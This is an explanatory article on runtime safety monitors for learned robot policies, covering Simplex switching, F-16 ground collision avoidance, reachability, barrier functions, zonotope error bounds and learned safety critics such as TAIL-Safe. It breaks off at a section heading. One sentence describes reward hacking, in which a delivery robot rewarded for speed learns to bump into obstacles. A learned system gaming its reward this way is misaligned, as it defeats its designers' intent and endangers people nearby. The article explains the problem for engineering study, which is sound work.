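# Predictive safety monitors for learned robot policies, and how a meta-reasoner weighs objectives to restore safety

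## What a runtime safety monitor watches and what it can change

A runtime safety monitor is a program that runs alongside a robot's controller, checks the robot's state and next command, and raises an alarm when the robot is on course to do something it must not do. Another part of the system has to respond to the alarm, either by overriding the command or by switching the motors to a simpler controller. Once the danger has passed, the system also has to decide what to do about the task the robot was performing. Engineers have worked on such systems since the 1990s, mostly for factories and aircraft. They now matter for robots in general because many robots run on learned policies, and nobody can tell by inspecting a trained neural network what it will do in a corridor it wasn't trained on.

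For example, a hospital delivery robot might be driving at 2 m/s down a corridor blocked by a cart. Its brakes can slow it at 2 m/s², but they take half a second to engage after an alarm. The robot must never hit the cart, and it should also meet its delivery deadline, which it will miss if it stops and nobody moves the cart.

### How a robot learns a policy, and what testing misses

A policy is the function that maps what the robot observes, such as camera images or distances from a laser scanner, to the action it takes. In a learned policy, a neural network computes this function. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces their actions from the same observations. Reinforcement learning uses a reward, a number that the designers assign to good and bad outcomes. The robot tries different actions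 over many episodes, often in simulation, and training shifts the policy towards behaviour that leads to more reward. Much of the recent progress in tasks such as folding clothes or making coffee has come from large-scale imitation learning (Agia, 2026, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*). The most capable of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions.

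Demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrators met, and a network can fit those too closely (overfitting). A reward only approximates what its designers want, and a policy can earn it in ways they would have ruled out (reward hacking). In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) list both among the reasons for distrusting learned policies. A delivery robot that is rewarded heavily for speed and penalized lightly for each bump may learn to bump into things to go faster. Designers can raise the penalty, but as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, the right weight is hard to find, and including safety in the reward does not guarantee that the robot will behave safely in operation.

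The larger problem comes after deployment, when a policy may face situations that differ from those it trained on. This is called distribution shift, and the difference can be slight. Agia reports that VLAs remain sensitive to lighting, to an object's shape or position, and even to the phrasing of the instruction. Errors then compound. A slightly wrong steering command puts the robot a few centimetres off the path its demonstrators drove. The camera view from there is rarer in the training data, so the next command is likely to be worse and take the robot further off the path. A network that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because a wrong label on one photograph does not change the next photograph.

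Good test results are limited evidence that a robot is safe. If a robot hits something once in 10,000 deliveries, about 95% of test campaigns of 500 deliveries each will record no collision. Tests also sample only the situations that somebody thought of. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) add in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that each stage can lose or distort some of the information passing from the sensors through perception and planning to the motors, so a high benchmark score for one model does not establish that the integrated system fails safely.

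In a factory, engineers can limit the risk from a robot by keeping people out and fitting an emergency stop. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers robots that work close to people, in homes or in nursing care, and assumes that no amount of preparation removes the risk entirely. A robot can misperceive its surroundings, or a part can suddenly break, so something has to monitor the robot while it runs.

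### Violations and task failures

The literature defines trouble for a monitor in two ways that are easy to confuse, as a safety violation or as a task failure. A violation is an event that the safety specification forbids, such as a collision or leaving a permitted zone. A task failure is an episode that ends with the task unfinished, whether or not anything unsafe happened. If the delivery robot waits behind the cart until the deadline has passed, it has failed its task without committing a violation. A robot that instead clips the cart, pushes past and arrives early has committed a violation, even though the delivery log records a success.

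Control engineers have distinguished safety from performance for decades. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, divided the states of an industrial plant into operational states, mishap states that bring damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. Their safety specifications exclude the mishap states, while their performance specifications cover matters like response time. Much recent work on learned policies measures only task failure. Agia, for example, defines failure detection as telling, as early as possible, whether a policy will fail to complete its task. Detecting task failure is useful, and a policy that has gone wrong on its task may well be about to hit something, but a high detection rate for unfinished tasks is not evidence that a monitor will detect most collisions.

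Engineers can write down what the robot must avoid, or let a program learn it. Written specifications often use temporal logic, a notation that adds operators for "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Manganaris and colleagues illustrate it with an office robot that has to keep visiting two offices, must never enter the conference room while it is busy, and has to visit the break room at some point. In signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities, one could write the delivery robot's requirements as

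□ (d ≥ c) ∧ ◇[0,T] delivered

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, c a clearance that the designers choose, and T the time left until the deadline. The symbol □ means "at every moment" and ◇ "at some moment", here within the next T seconds. Breaking the □ clause is a violation, and breaking the ◇ clause is a task failure. The notation also yields a margin, d − c, which is more use to a monitor than a bare yes or no.

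Some important properties don't fit this form. Some depend on physical states that the robot cannot sense, as Zheng and colleagues observe, and others take too long to compute while it moves. Nobody has a formula for "the robot is handling the tray clumsily", either. In these cases, a monitor can learn what counts as failure from past runs, either from labelled failures or, as in Agia's work, with the help of successful runs that show normal behaviour. However, nobody can read what the monitor has learned and check it. Written rules can also fail, because d comes from perception. If the camera misses the cart, the formula appears to hold until impact.

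### Reporting a violation and forecasting one

The simplest monitor checks whether the robot meets the specification now. When d drops below c, it raises an alarm, which records the violation but comes too late to prevent it. The monitor has to anticipate a collision to prevent it, because a moving robot cannot stop at once. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, the states that break no rule at this moment, from the safe set, the states from which the robot can still avoid every violation. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it has left the safe set because braking can no longer prevent a crash. A monitor therefore has to trigger a response before the robot leaves the safe set, whose boundary depends in practice on which controller will take over and how hard it can brake. Some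 designs use a buffer, a stricter limit on the present state that leaves room to react. Others compute a forecast from a model of the robot's motion or learn one from past runs.

The prediction horizon is how far ahead a monitor forecasts. The lead time is the time between an alarm and the violation it warns of. A long horizon does not ensure a long lead time. A monitor that forecasts five seconds ahead may not reach its alarm threshold until the last second, or the cart may roll out of a doorway too late for an early alarm. The delivery robot also can't use the first half-second of any lead time, because its brakes take that long to engage.

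A false alarm is an alarm in an episode where no violation would have happened, and a missed violation is a violation with no alarm before it. The false-alarm rate is the share of violation-free episodes in which the monitor raises an alarm. Some researchers count time steps instead of episodes, which can make the same monitor look far better. Which error is worse depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast elevator doors, where a false alarm does little harm because people can usually take the stairs, with the system that keeps F-16 fighters from hitting the ground. During that system's development, one pilot indicated that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off, leaving them without its protection in real emergencies.

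These errors are hard to count. When the robot brakes and no collision follows, the alarm may have been false, or the braking may have prevented the collision. One solution is to let the policy keep running after the alarm, in simulation or somewhere harmless, and see how the episode ends. Agia counts a detection as correct if the warning comes at any step of an episode that ends in failure, and measures detection time separately. Without the detection time, a monitor that raised its alarm at the last instant would score as well as one that left ten seconds to act.

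### Once round the loop

In the corridor the policy proposes a command: keep driving at 2 m/s. The monitor takes the robot's present state and this command, works out the state that the command would lead to, and judges whether it lies in the safe set. If it does, a switch passes the command on unchanged. If it does not, the switch discards the command and gives control to the backup controller, a simpler and trusted controller that in this robot does little more than brake. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, with x for the present state, u_des for the policy's command, u_b for the backup controller's command, F for the model of the robot's motion and C_S for the safe set, the command that reaches the motors is

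u_act = u_des if F(x, u_des) lies in C_S, and u_b otherwise.

Suppose the backup controller can keep the robot in C_S from any starting point in C_S. Then every step ends in C_S, because the robot executes either a command that passed the check, which leads to C_S, or the backup controller's command, which keeps it there. This holds whether the commands being checked come from an excellent policy, a broken one or a human. However, it depends on the motion model, the estimate of the current state and the backup controller, and an error in any of them voids the guarantee.

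Zheng and colleagues describe the arrangement as a separation of capability from authority. The policy keeps its skill but controls the motors only while the conditions for safe operation hold. A component called a shield can reject or alter a single command, for instance by cutting 2 m/s to 1 m/s, and leave the policy otherwise in charge. An intervention is any change the system makes to the robot's behaviour because of an alarm, from altering one command to taking control away from the policy completely.

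Neither the monitor nor the switch that overrides the policy repairs it. Suppose a robot has stopped behind a cart. Once the danger has passed, the switch hands control back to the same policy, which receives an image of the same cart and may well propose to drive on. The robot could instead wait, take another corridor, call someone to move the cart, or give up on the deadline. A meta-reasoner is a controller that makes this choice by deciding which process controls the robot, with which objectives and after how much deliberation. It needs some ranking of the objectives, for instance one that never accepts a collision to make a delivery on time.

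### From factory upgrades to aircraft

The monitor, switch and backup come from the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues designed to let factories replace control software without shutting down. They describe a plant that never installed a process improvement that had worked in a pilot plant, because the last attempt to modify the code had halted production. The standard safeguard, running the same program on several computers and taking a majority vote, made upgrades harder. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the upgrade would always be outvoted, and if they upgraded a majority, one bug could bring down the system. Simplex instead pairs components that behave differently but both meet the requirements, as an oxygen mask and a cabin's pressurised air both keep passengers alive.

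By 2001, when Lui Sha published "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", the Simplex architecture had become a switch between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, according to Crenshaw (2008). The Boeing 777 similarly backs up its new, complex normal flight controller with a second one that follows control laws from the older 747. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have since applied Simplex to components trained by reinforcement learning.

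Plain copies work even less well as backups for learned components, since three copies of one network make the same mistake at the same moment. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives such shared faults as a reason to combine different algorithms or sensors, and applies the idea to perception as well as control. The difficult part is still the rule for switching to the backup controller. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the rule's quality depends on how well engineers can characterise the region from which the backup can recover. The backup takes over unnecessarily if they draw that region too small, and too late if they draw it too large.

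Aviation developed the same idea under the name run time assurance. A prominent example is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, where a human pilot has the role that the learned policy has in the delivery robot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, saving the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

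The international standards organisation ASTM published *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017) for unmanned aircraft. Its successor, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time. A developer can use a complex function that traditional methods could not certify, as long as the parts around it, including the safety monitor, the switch and the recovery function, meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. One appendix uses a machine-learning autopilot as its example.

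Avoiding collisions is in some ways harder for a delivery robot in a hospital corridor than for an F-16. The F-16 system has a digital map of the terrain, the terrain doesn't move, and one kind of manoeuvre works for every recovery. In the corridor, people walk into the robot's path, and even braking can do harm if somebody is running behind it with a stretcher.

Aircraft designers have already met a version of the meta-reasoner's problem, because two alarms can call for different recoveries. Hobbs and colleagues consider an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted airspace. The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture keeps each monitor and each recovery function separate and deals with the most critical violation first, so the aircraft may climb away from the ground and through the airspace boundary. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that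 avoids both violations, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Hobbs and colleagues call the best design for multiple recoveries an area of active research. Their example involves only dangers, while the hospital robot also has a deadline.

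## Forecasting a violation from a model of the robot's motion

Engineers who know how a robot moves can compute where it will be a second or two from now, and build a monitor that raises its alarm when that computed future contains a violation. For the delivery robot, the calculation fits on one line. At 2 m/s the robot rolls on for half a second before its brakes engage and then slows at 2 m/s², so to stop it needs

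0.5 × 2 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 2 m.

Without braking, the robot would cover those 2 m in one second, so the alarm must come at least one second before the robot would otherwise hit the cart.

How early the alarm must come depends on the floor and the sensors. A wet floor that halves the braking to 1 m/s² raises the stopping distance to 3 m. If the laser scanner's readings can be off by 0.2 m, the monitor has to raise the alarm at a reading of 3.2 m, which is 1.6 seconds of driving. A monitor that still used the dry-floor stopping distance would raise the alarm at 2 m, and the robot would hit the cart at about 1.4 m/s.

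### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

A monitor can do without a formula for the stopping distance if it can simulate the stop. At every control step, it simulates the backup controller from the state that the policy's command would lead to. The command passes only if the simulated robot breaks no rule on the way and ends in a state where it can remain safe indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues call the set of such end states the backup set. Write C_A for the constraint set, C_b for the backup set and φ(i; x) for the state that the robot reaches from x after i steps under the backup controller. The state x then belongs to the safe set if

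φ(i; x) lies in C_A for i = 0, …, N − 1, and φ(N; x) lies in C_b.

For the delivery robot, the backup set consists of standing still, clear of obstacles. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its designers might use a circle it can fly safely for as long as necessary, and a spacecraft's designers might use a safe orbit. The backup set lets a simulation of a few seconds establish lasting safety, because a robot that has stopped can remain stopped, although someone could still push a cart into it.

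Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second, so the robot travels 0.2 m between checks, and the cart is 2.5 m ahead. If the robot drives on for one step, it will be 2.3 m away, and the simulated stop ends 0.3 m short of the cart, so the monitor allows the command. At the second check, the simulated stop ends 0.1 m short, and the monitor allows the command again. At the third check, driving on would leave 1.9 m, and the simulated robot hits the cart. The monitor rejects the command, and the real robot brakes from 2.1 m and stops with 0.1 m to spare.

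The simulation covers the backup controller and only one command from the policy, so the monitor doesn't have to forecast the camera images a learned policy would receive over several seconds. The backup controller doesn't have to be trustworthy. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a neural network could propose the backup manoeuvres, as long as the monitor checks each one. If the network fails to find a safe manoeuvre at some step, the robot follows the last one that passed.

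A simulation can miss a collision because the computer checks the simulated path only at separate moments, and the path could cut through an obstacle between two of them. Designers can reduce this risk by using shorter time steps or enlarging the obstacles slightly. Long manoeuvres are a harder problem because small errors in the starting state or the model grow as the simulation runs.

### Computing where recovery becomes impossible

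Reachability analysis works out in advance which states a system can reach, or which states can lead to unsafe ones, whereas simulation tests one state at a time. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish a forward reachable set, which contains every state the robot might reach from a given starting region, from a backward reachable set, which contains every state from which the robot might end up in a given target region. If the target region is the set of collision states, the monitor can use the backward set to identify where safety is no longer guaranteed.

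A value function stores the result. For the delivery robot at distance d from the cart and speed v, with braking as its only escape, it is

V(d, v) = d − 0.5v − v²/4,

which is the distance that would remain between robot and cart after the hardest possible stop. At 3 m and 2 m/s, V is 1 m. At 1.5 m and the same speed it is −0.5 m, so a collision is certain. The states where V = 0, the zero level of the function, form the boundary of the safe set. That boundary lies at 0.75 m for a robot moving at 1 m/s, at 2 m for 2 m/s and at 3.75 m for 3 m/s.

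Few robots have a value function that anyone can write down like this. The usual method starts from a margin m(x), here the distance to the nearest obstacle, and applies a rule over and over until the values settle:

V(x) = min{ m(x), max over u of min over w of V(x′) }

Here x′ is the state that follows x under the command u and a disturbance w, such as a slippery patch of floor. The rule treats control as a game in which the robot picks the best command and then faces the worst possible disturbance. Since the maximum runs over every available command, V also covers manoeuvres like steering around the cart. The resulting safe set can be larger than that of a braking-only backup, but the robot can use the extra states only if its backup controller can steer.

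One can also put a fixed policy in place of the best command, and then V describes what this particular policy will do. Jeong and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, do this for policies that pursue a goal a person has chosen. They use the opposite sign and include the goal, so that

V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ l(s), V(s′) } },

where h is positive in forbidden states, l is zero or negative once the robot has reached its goal, and s′ is the state to which the policy leads next. V is negative only if the robot gets to the goal without a violation on the way. A positive value can therefore mean a coming collision, or merely a robot that will never arrive, and a monitor that needs to tell violations from task failures has to compute the two separately.

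The standard computation stores V on a grid of states, and Manganaris and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, distance and speed need 10,000 grid points. A drone that needs eight variables for its position, velocity and tilt would need 10¹⁶. Researchers have trained neural networks to approximate V instead, but this loses the guarantee.

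### Checking a barrier function

A barrier function gives the monitor a number to check at each step, without simulating a manoeuvre or looking anything up in a grid. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, require the following of a barrier function B, where B′ is the rate at which B changes as the robot moves under its policy:

B(x) ≥ 0 at every state where the robot may start;

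B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state;

B′(x) + B(x) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0.

The condition on B′ limits how fast B may fall. When B is 2, it may fall by at most 2 per second, and when B is 0.1, by at most 0.1 per second. At worst, B shrinks like e^(−t), which approaches zero without crossing it. A robot that starts where B is non-negative therefore never reaches an unsafe state. Manganaris and colleagues use the opposite sign, with B negative where the robot is safe, so anyone combining formulas from different papers has to check which convention each one uses.

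Without the brake delay, the delivery robot would need v²/4 metres to stop, so we can use B = d − v²/4. Under full braking, the distance to the cart and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so B′ = 0 and the condition holds. At a steady 2 m/s, B′ = −2, and the condition fails once B drops below 2, which happens 3 m from the cart, even though full braking would not have to start until 1 m. The barrier condition flags the robot much earlier because it also rules out approaching the boundary too fast.

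Designers can let the robot drive at full speed until it is 1.5 m from the cart by replacing B(x) in the condition with 4B(x). Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a choice between a gradual response that begins well inside the safe set and an abrupt one near its edge. In the gradual version, a safety filter can pick the command closest to the policy's that still meets the condition. With the original condition and the cart 2.5 m away, the filter would slow the robot at 0.5 m/s², a quarter of its full braking.

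Finding a valid B is the hard part. Distance alone isn't valid, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards. When a robot is 0.1 m from the cart and moving towards it at 2 m/s, the distance is still positive, but no command can immediately make it shrink slowly enough. For complicated robots, researchers often train a neural network to serve as B, penalising it wherever it breaks one of the conditions. Training covers only a finite number of states, so the network may break a condition in others. Formal verification can rule this out if the dynamics are known, and statistical tests can bound its probability.

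### Estimating the time left

Yu and colleagues built two monitors for systems that can be run and observed but whose equations of motion are unknown. The policy and barrier function were learned together, and either may be faulty.

Their certificate policy monitor checks whether the present state is unsafe or breaks a condition on B. It estimates B′ by dividing the change in B between two successive observations by the time between them. Their predictive policy monitor estimates how long it will take until the system reaches the unsafe set, until B drops below zero, and until the condition on B′ fails. The user sets a threshold for each of these times, and the monitor warns when any estimate falls below its threshold. (The formal definition in the paper prints the inequality the other way round, but the introduction describes the rule like this.)

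The monitor estimates the time left without simulating the policy. It uses the system's current position and velocity to calculate the shortest time in which the system could reach the set in question if it could accelerate in any direction, up to a maximum. Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 2 m/s, the cart is 5 m ahead, and the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s². The robot would reach the cart in 2.5 seconds at a steady speed, but the estimate is about 1.4 seconds, the time it would take if it accelerated all the way. The estimate would be the same even if the policy were about to brake. With a threshold of two seconds, a robot parked 1 m from a wall would set off the alarm for as long as it stood there, because it could reach the wall in one second. If the maximum acceleration is right, the estimate is a lower limit on the time left, but it is a poor guide to what the robot will do.

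The experiments used two simulations, a delivery drone flying among 1,024 other drones and a ship on a river with 32 other ships. The drone's original policy kept it out of the unsafe set 93.99% of the time. To repair the policy with the monitors, Yu and colleagues ran the drone from 1,000 random starting points and collected every state at which the monitor warned. They grouped these states by the condition on B that each one concerned, then retrained the policy and the barrier function with penalties for breaking the conditions at those states. As a baseline, they repaired the policy using only states in which the drone was already unsafe.

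| Source of the new training data | States collected | Time outside the unsafe set | Time with B ≥ 0 | Time the condition on B′ held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Baseline | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Certificate policy monitor | 548 | 99.13% | 100.00% | 90.66% |
| Predictive monitor, thresholds 0, 0, −1 | 146 | 99.06% | 100.00% | 90.11% |
| Predictive monitor, thresholds 0, 1, −5 | 355 | 98.67% | 100.00% | 90.12% |
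| Predictive monitor, thresholds 2, 2, 0 | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100.00% | 91.67% |

The thresholds are for the unsafe set, B below zero, and the condition on B′, in that order. A negative threshold allows small breaches. Each figure is an average over 50 further runs.

The repair clearly helped. The baseline collected more states than the certificate monitor but improved the policy less, so states that lead up to a violation seem to make better training data than states where it has already happened. The differences between the monitors are too small to rank them.

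The percentages are shares of time, so a drone that is safe for 99.13% of a two-minute flight still spends about one second in the unsafe set, which is long enough for a collision. The table also shows that the repaired barrier function, B, was non-negative 100.00% of the time, even though the drone was in the unsafe set for 0.87% of it. B must therefore have been non-negative in unsafe states, which a valid barrier function never is. A monitor that checked only B would have raised no alarm at those moments.

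The ship's original policy was already safe almost all the time, so the researchers kept it and repaired only the barrier function. They retrained the function twice, on 15,000 and then 20,000 monitored runs, after which it violated its conditions far less often.

The evidence that the predictive monitor warns in time is much weaker. Yu and colleagues plot the estimates for individual runs of the drone and the ship, and in these runs the estimate for B turns negative before the estimate for the unsafe set does. They report no lead times or false-alarm rate. They say that a repaired policy comes with no guarantee and could in principle be worse than the original, though they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

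### How sensor error becomes false alarms

A monitor that must never miss a violation has to allow for the worst error its sensors can make. Suppose the delivery robot's scanner is accurate to 0.2 m and the robot needs 2 m to stop on a dry floor. The monitor then has to raise the alarm at a reading of 2.2 m, when the cart may really be 2.4 m away. At 2.4 m, the robot could wait another 0.2 seconds before braking, so the alarm is false if the policy was going to brake at 2.3 m anyway.

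With several sensors and a history of readings, the possible errors form a more complicated shape. Many monitors represent it as a zonotope, a symmetrical region with a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_k, called generators:

Z = { c + d₁g₁ + … + d_kg_k, with every d_j between −1 and 1 }

Each generator describes one source of error and how far it can shift the estimate. The monitor raises an alarm if any point in the zonotope breaks the specification. New readings keep adding generators, and soon there are too many for a small computer to handle, so the monitor must periodically replace the zonotope with a simpler one that encloses it. The simpler zonotope includes states that the robot cannot be in, and some of these break the specification.

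In *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, a preprint from September 2026, Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues measured how much this simplification matters. They simulated a five-joint robot arm that had to stay out of a forbidden region, with errors from calibration, rounding and jitter in its joint sensors. Over 20 runs, with the same memory limit for each method, the best single simplification method gave false alarms at 29.68% of the events that should not have triggered one. Choosing among four methods each time cut this to between 1.76% and 5.08%, depending on the selection rule. No version missed a violation in about 700,000 events.

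These rates count events rather than episodes, so they give little indication of how often a robot would stop unnecessarily in a day. They also appear to omit some false alarms, because Krsmanović and colleagues compared against a monitor that never simplifies its zonotope, and sensor error would cause that monitor to raise false alarms too. The "predictive" in the title refers to the choice of method, which looks a few readings ahead, while the alarm itself concerns where the arm may be now.

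The monitor misses no violations by construction, since every simplified region contains the original one. This holds even in the fastest versions, where a small neural network chooses the simplification method, because every method available to it enlarges the region. A bad choice causes extra false alarms. However, the construction assumes that the real errors stay within their bounds, and no such bound exists when a camera fails to detect the cart at all.

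### Auto GCAS

The F-16's ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, uses this kind of forecast in service. It continually projects the path of its recovery manoeuvre, a 5g pull-up, and compares it with its terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the projected path touches the buffered terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

Hobbs, who works for the US Air Force, and colleagues list the developers' requirements for the collision avoidance system in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They report that this order, with collision prevention last, proved critical to the system's acceptance. To avoid doing harm, the system stays passive during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Otherwise, a faulty navigation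 unit could cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To avoid interfering, the system stays passive during landings, and the pilot can switch it off or select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

To define "interfere" precisely, the developers measured the time available, which is how long the manoeuvre could be delayed before it would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, pulled up when they felt they had to, and then rated the timing and their own anxiety. From the results, the developers set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so an automatic recovery that starts with less time available doesn't count as a nuisance.

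Time available also works as a measure for the delivery robot in the corridor. On a dry floor, the robot has zero time available when the cart is 2 m away and half a second when it is 3 m away. Hospital staff might well tolerate a different limit from fighter pilots, so a designer would have to measure the staff's limit.

### Wrong models, long horizons and other people

All these forecasts can fail when the model is wrong, as it was on the wet floor. Hobbs and colleagues discuss two remedies. Engineers can build a more detailed model, but this takes a lot of work, and the detailed model sometimes predicts less accurately than the simple one. Or they can add a disturbance with known limits to the model and require the robot to stay safe under any disturbance within those limits. If the braking could be anything from 1 to 2 m/s², the delivery robot would have to start braking 3 m from every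 obstacle. This is a metre earlier than necessary on a dry floor, and the robot might never get through a ward where people leave equipment along the walls.

This caution grows with the forecast horizon. Suppose a person in the corridor can walk at up to 1.5 m/s in any direction. In the 1.5 seconds the robot takes to stop on a dry floor, the person can cover 2.25 m, so the robot needs 4.25 m instead of 2 m to be certain of stopping before they meet. A monitor that forecast five seconds ahead would have to treat everything within 7.5 m of the person as possibly occupied, and in a hospital corridor it would raise an alarm nearly all the time.

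Approximation makes the problem worse when a neural network controls the robot. To compute a forward reachable set, a program has to enclose, at every step, all the commands the network might give and then all the states those commands might lead to. Early methods used boxes, which fit badly, and the excess compounded from step to step. Better shapes have helped, but Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have mostly demonstrated these methods on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. The methods also need an accurate model in a particular mathematical form.

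People are the hardest part of the corridor to model. A model that allows for every step a person could take ignores that people usually move out of a robot's way, but one that relies on their moving will sometimes be wrong. One compromise is to compute how likely each future position is and keep the robot out of the likely ones. Manganaris and colleagues cite a real-world robot that navigates around people this way. The method gives a probability instead of certainty, and that probability is only as good as the model of human behaviour. The drone experiments avoided this problem because the other 1,024 drones flew predefined routes.

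## Learning to predict violations from past runs

A forecast from a motion model needs equations for everything that moves, and nobody has good ones for people in a hospital corridor. But a hospital that has used delivery robots for a year has recordings of thousands of trips, some of which went wrong. A monitor can learn from these recordings which situations tend to come before safety violations.

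The labels on the recordings determine whether the monitor learns to predict violations or task failures. Most recent experiments use task failures, which are much easier to collect because they happen more often. A robot arm in a laboratory may drop its object in half of its attempts, but a hospital would stop using a delivery robot that hit things that often.

### The safety critic

A safety critic is a learned function Q(s, a) that estimates the chance of a future violation if the robot takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. It gives less weight to violations that are further away:

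Q(s, a) = P(violation now) + γ P(violation in 1 step) + γ² P(violation in 2 steps) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the episode ends at the first violation. Now let c(s) be 1 if s is a violation and 0 otherwise, s′ the next state and π(s′) the policy's action there. Separating the first term from the rest gives the Bellman equation, which ties the value at one step to the value at the next:

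Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ E[Q(s′, π(s′))]

E stands for the average over whatever might happen next. Training goes through the recorded steps and adjusts the network until the two sides of the equation roughly agree. Suppose a recording ends with the robot hitting a cart, and every similar approach also ended in a collision. With γ = 0.95, the value is 1 at the moment of impact, 0.95 one step before it, and 0.36 twenty steps before it. If half of the robots in that earliest state had swerved in time, its value would be 0.18.

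Discounting has the same effect as assuming that the episode has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step for some unrelated reason. Such an ending would come after 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, so the critic predicts roughly that far ahead.

| γ | Horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | At ten steps per second | Value of a certain collision two seconds away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 steps | 1 second | 0.12 |
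| 0.95 | 20 steps | 2 seconds | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 10 seconds | 0.82 |

The value combines how likely a violation is with how soon it would come. With γ = 0.95, a value of 0.36 could mean a certain collision in two seconds or a 38% chance of one at the next step. A system can switch to a recovery policy when the value passes a threshold, as Recovery RL does, but the threshold alone doesn't determine how much time the robot will have left.

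### TAIL-Safe

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, trained a critic for a robot arm that picks up objects. Their Q is a margin instead of a probability:

Q(s, a) = min{ h(s, a), γ Q(s′, π(s′)) }

The function h scores the present moment and is positive while the task is on course. Because of the minimum, Q reflects the worst moment still to come. Engineers compute similar value functions from a motion model, but here a network learns Q from recorded runs. A negative Q means the policy will probably fail the task. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is about 100 steps, or five seconds, which is about the length of the tasks.

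The score h combines three short-term criteria:

- Visibility measures how close the object is to the centre of the wrist camera's image.
- Recognizability measures how closely the policy's internal encoding of the image resembles its encodings of the demonstrations.
- Graspability measures how well the gripper's pose after the proposed action would match a good grasp.

The right balance changes during a task. The gripper should keep the object in view as it approaches, but it can't avoid blocking the camera when it closes. A small network called WeightNet therefore sets the weights at each step. With WeightNet, h correctly classified all 152 successful runs and 116 of 118 failed ones. With equal weights, it classified every run as a failure. However, WeightNet's training set also had 152 successful and 118 failed runs, so Ahmed and Begum may have tested it on the runs it learned from.

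To collect failures without breaking anything, the researchers photographed the workspace for five minutes and reconstructed it with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as small coloured blobs and can render it from new viewpoints. They ran the policy in this reconstruction about 500 times per task. They moved objects by up to 5 cm, turned them by up to 30°, added noise and pushed the robot towards states where it was likely to fail. About 40% of the runs failed.

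The trained Q also supplies the recovery step. When the policy proposes an action with a negative Q, TAIL-Safe changes the action slightly in the direction that raises Q fastest:

a ← a + 0.05 ∇Q/‖∇Q‖

It repeats this until Q is no longer negative or it has made ten changes, making 2.3 changes on average. The robot executes the altered action and then returns to its policy. Q(s, a) suits this because it describes taking one chosen action and following the policy afterwards.

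The recovery step needs Q to rise towards safe actions. In a test from 200 unsafe states, recovery succeeded only 20% of the time when Q had no special training. Limiting how abruptly Q could change raised this to 35%. Adding a training term that makes Q peak at actions from successful runs and fall off around them raised it to 100%. A learned barrier function detected unsafe states almost as well as TAIL-Safe, but 97.4% of its slopes in the unsafe region were close to zero, and recovery succeeded only 6.9% of the time.

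The full system produced these results, with objects displaced and rotated within the same limits as in training:

| Task | Setting | Runs per condition | Success without TAIL-Safe | Success with TAIL-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a candy | Simulation | 200 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Pick-and-place | Simulation | 200 | 23.3% | 100% |
| Picking a candy | Real robot | 50 | 25.0% | 100% |
| Pick-and-place | Real robot | 50 | 20.0% | 100% |

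Some of these figures can't be exactly right, because 25.0% of 50 runs is 12.5 runs and 23.3% of 200 is 46.6, but the improvement is far too large to come from rounding. The 100% success rate is uncertain, because a robot that failed 5% of the time would still have an 8% chance of succeeding 50 times in a row. Ahmed and Begum call Q's predictions unreliable for objects displaced further than in training, although they report on their project page that Q flagged every extreme case they staged on the real arm.

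### A high AUROC and a short warning

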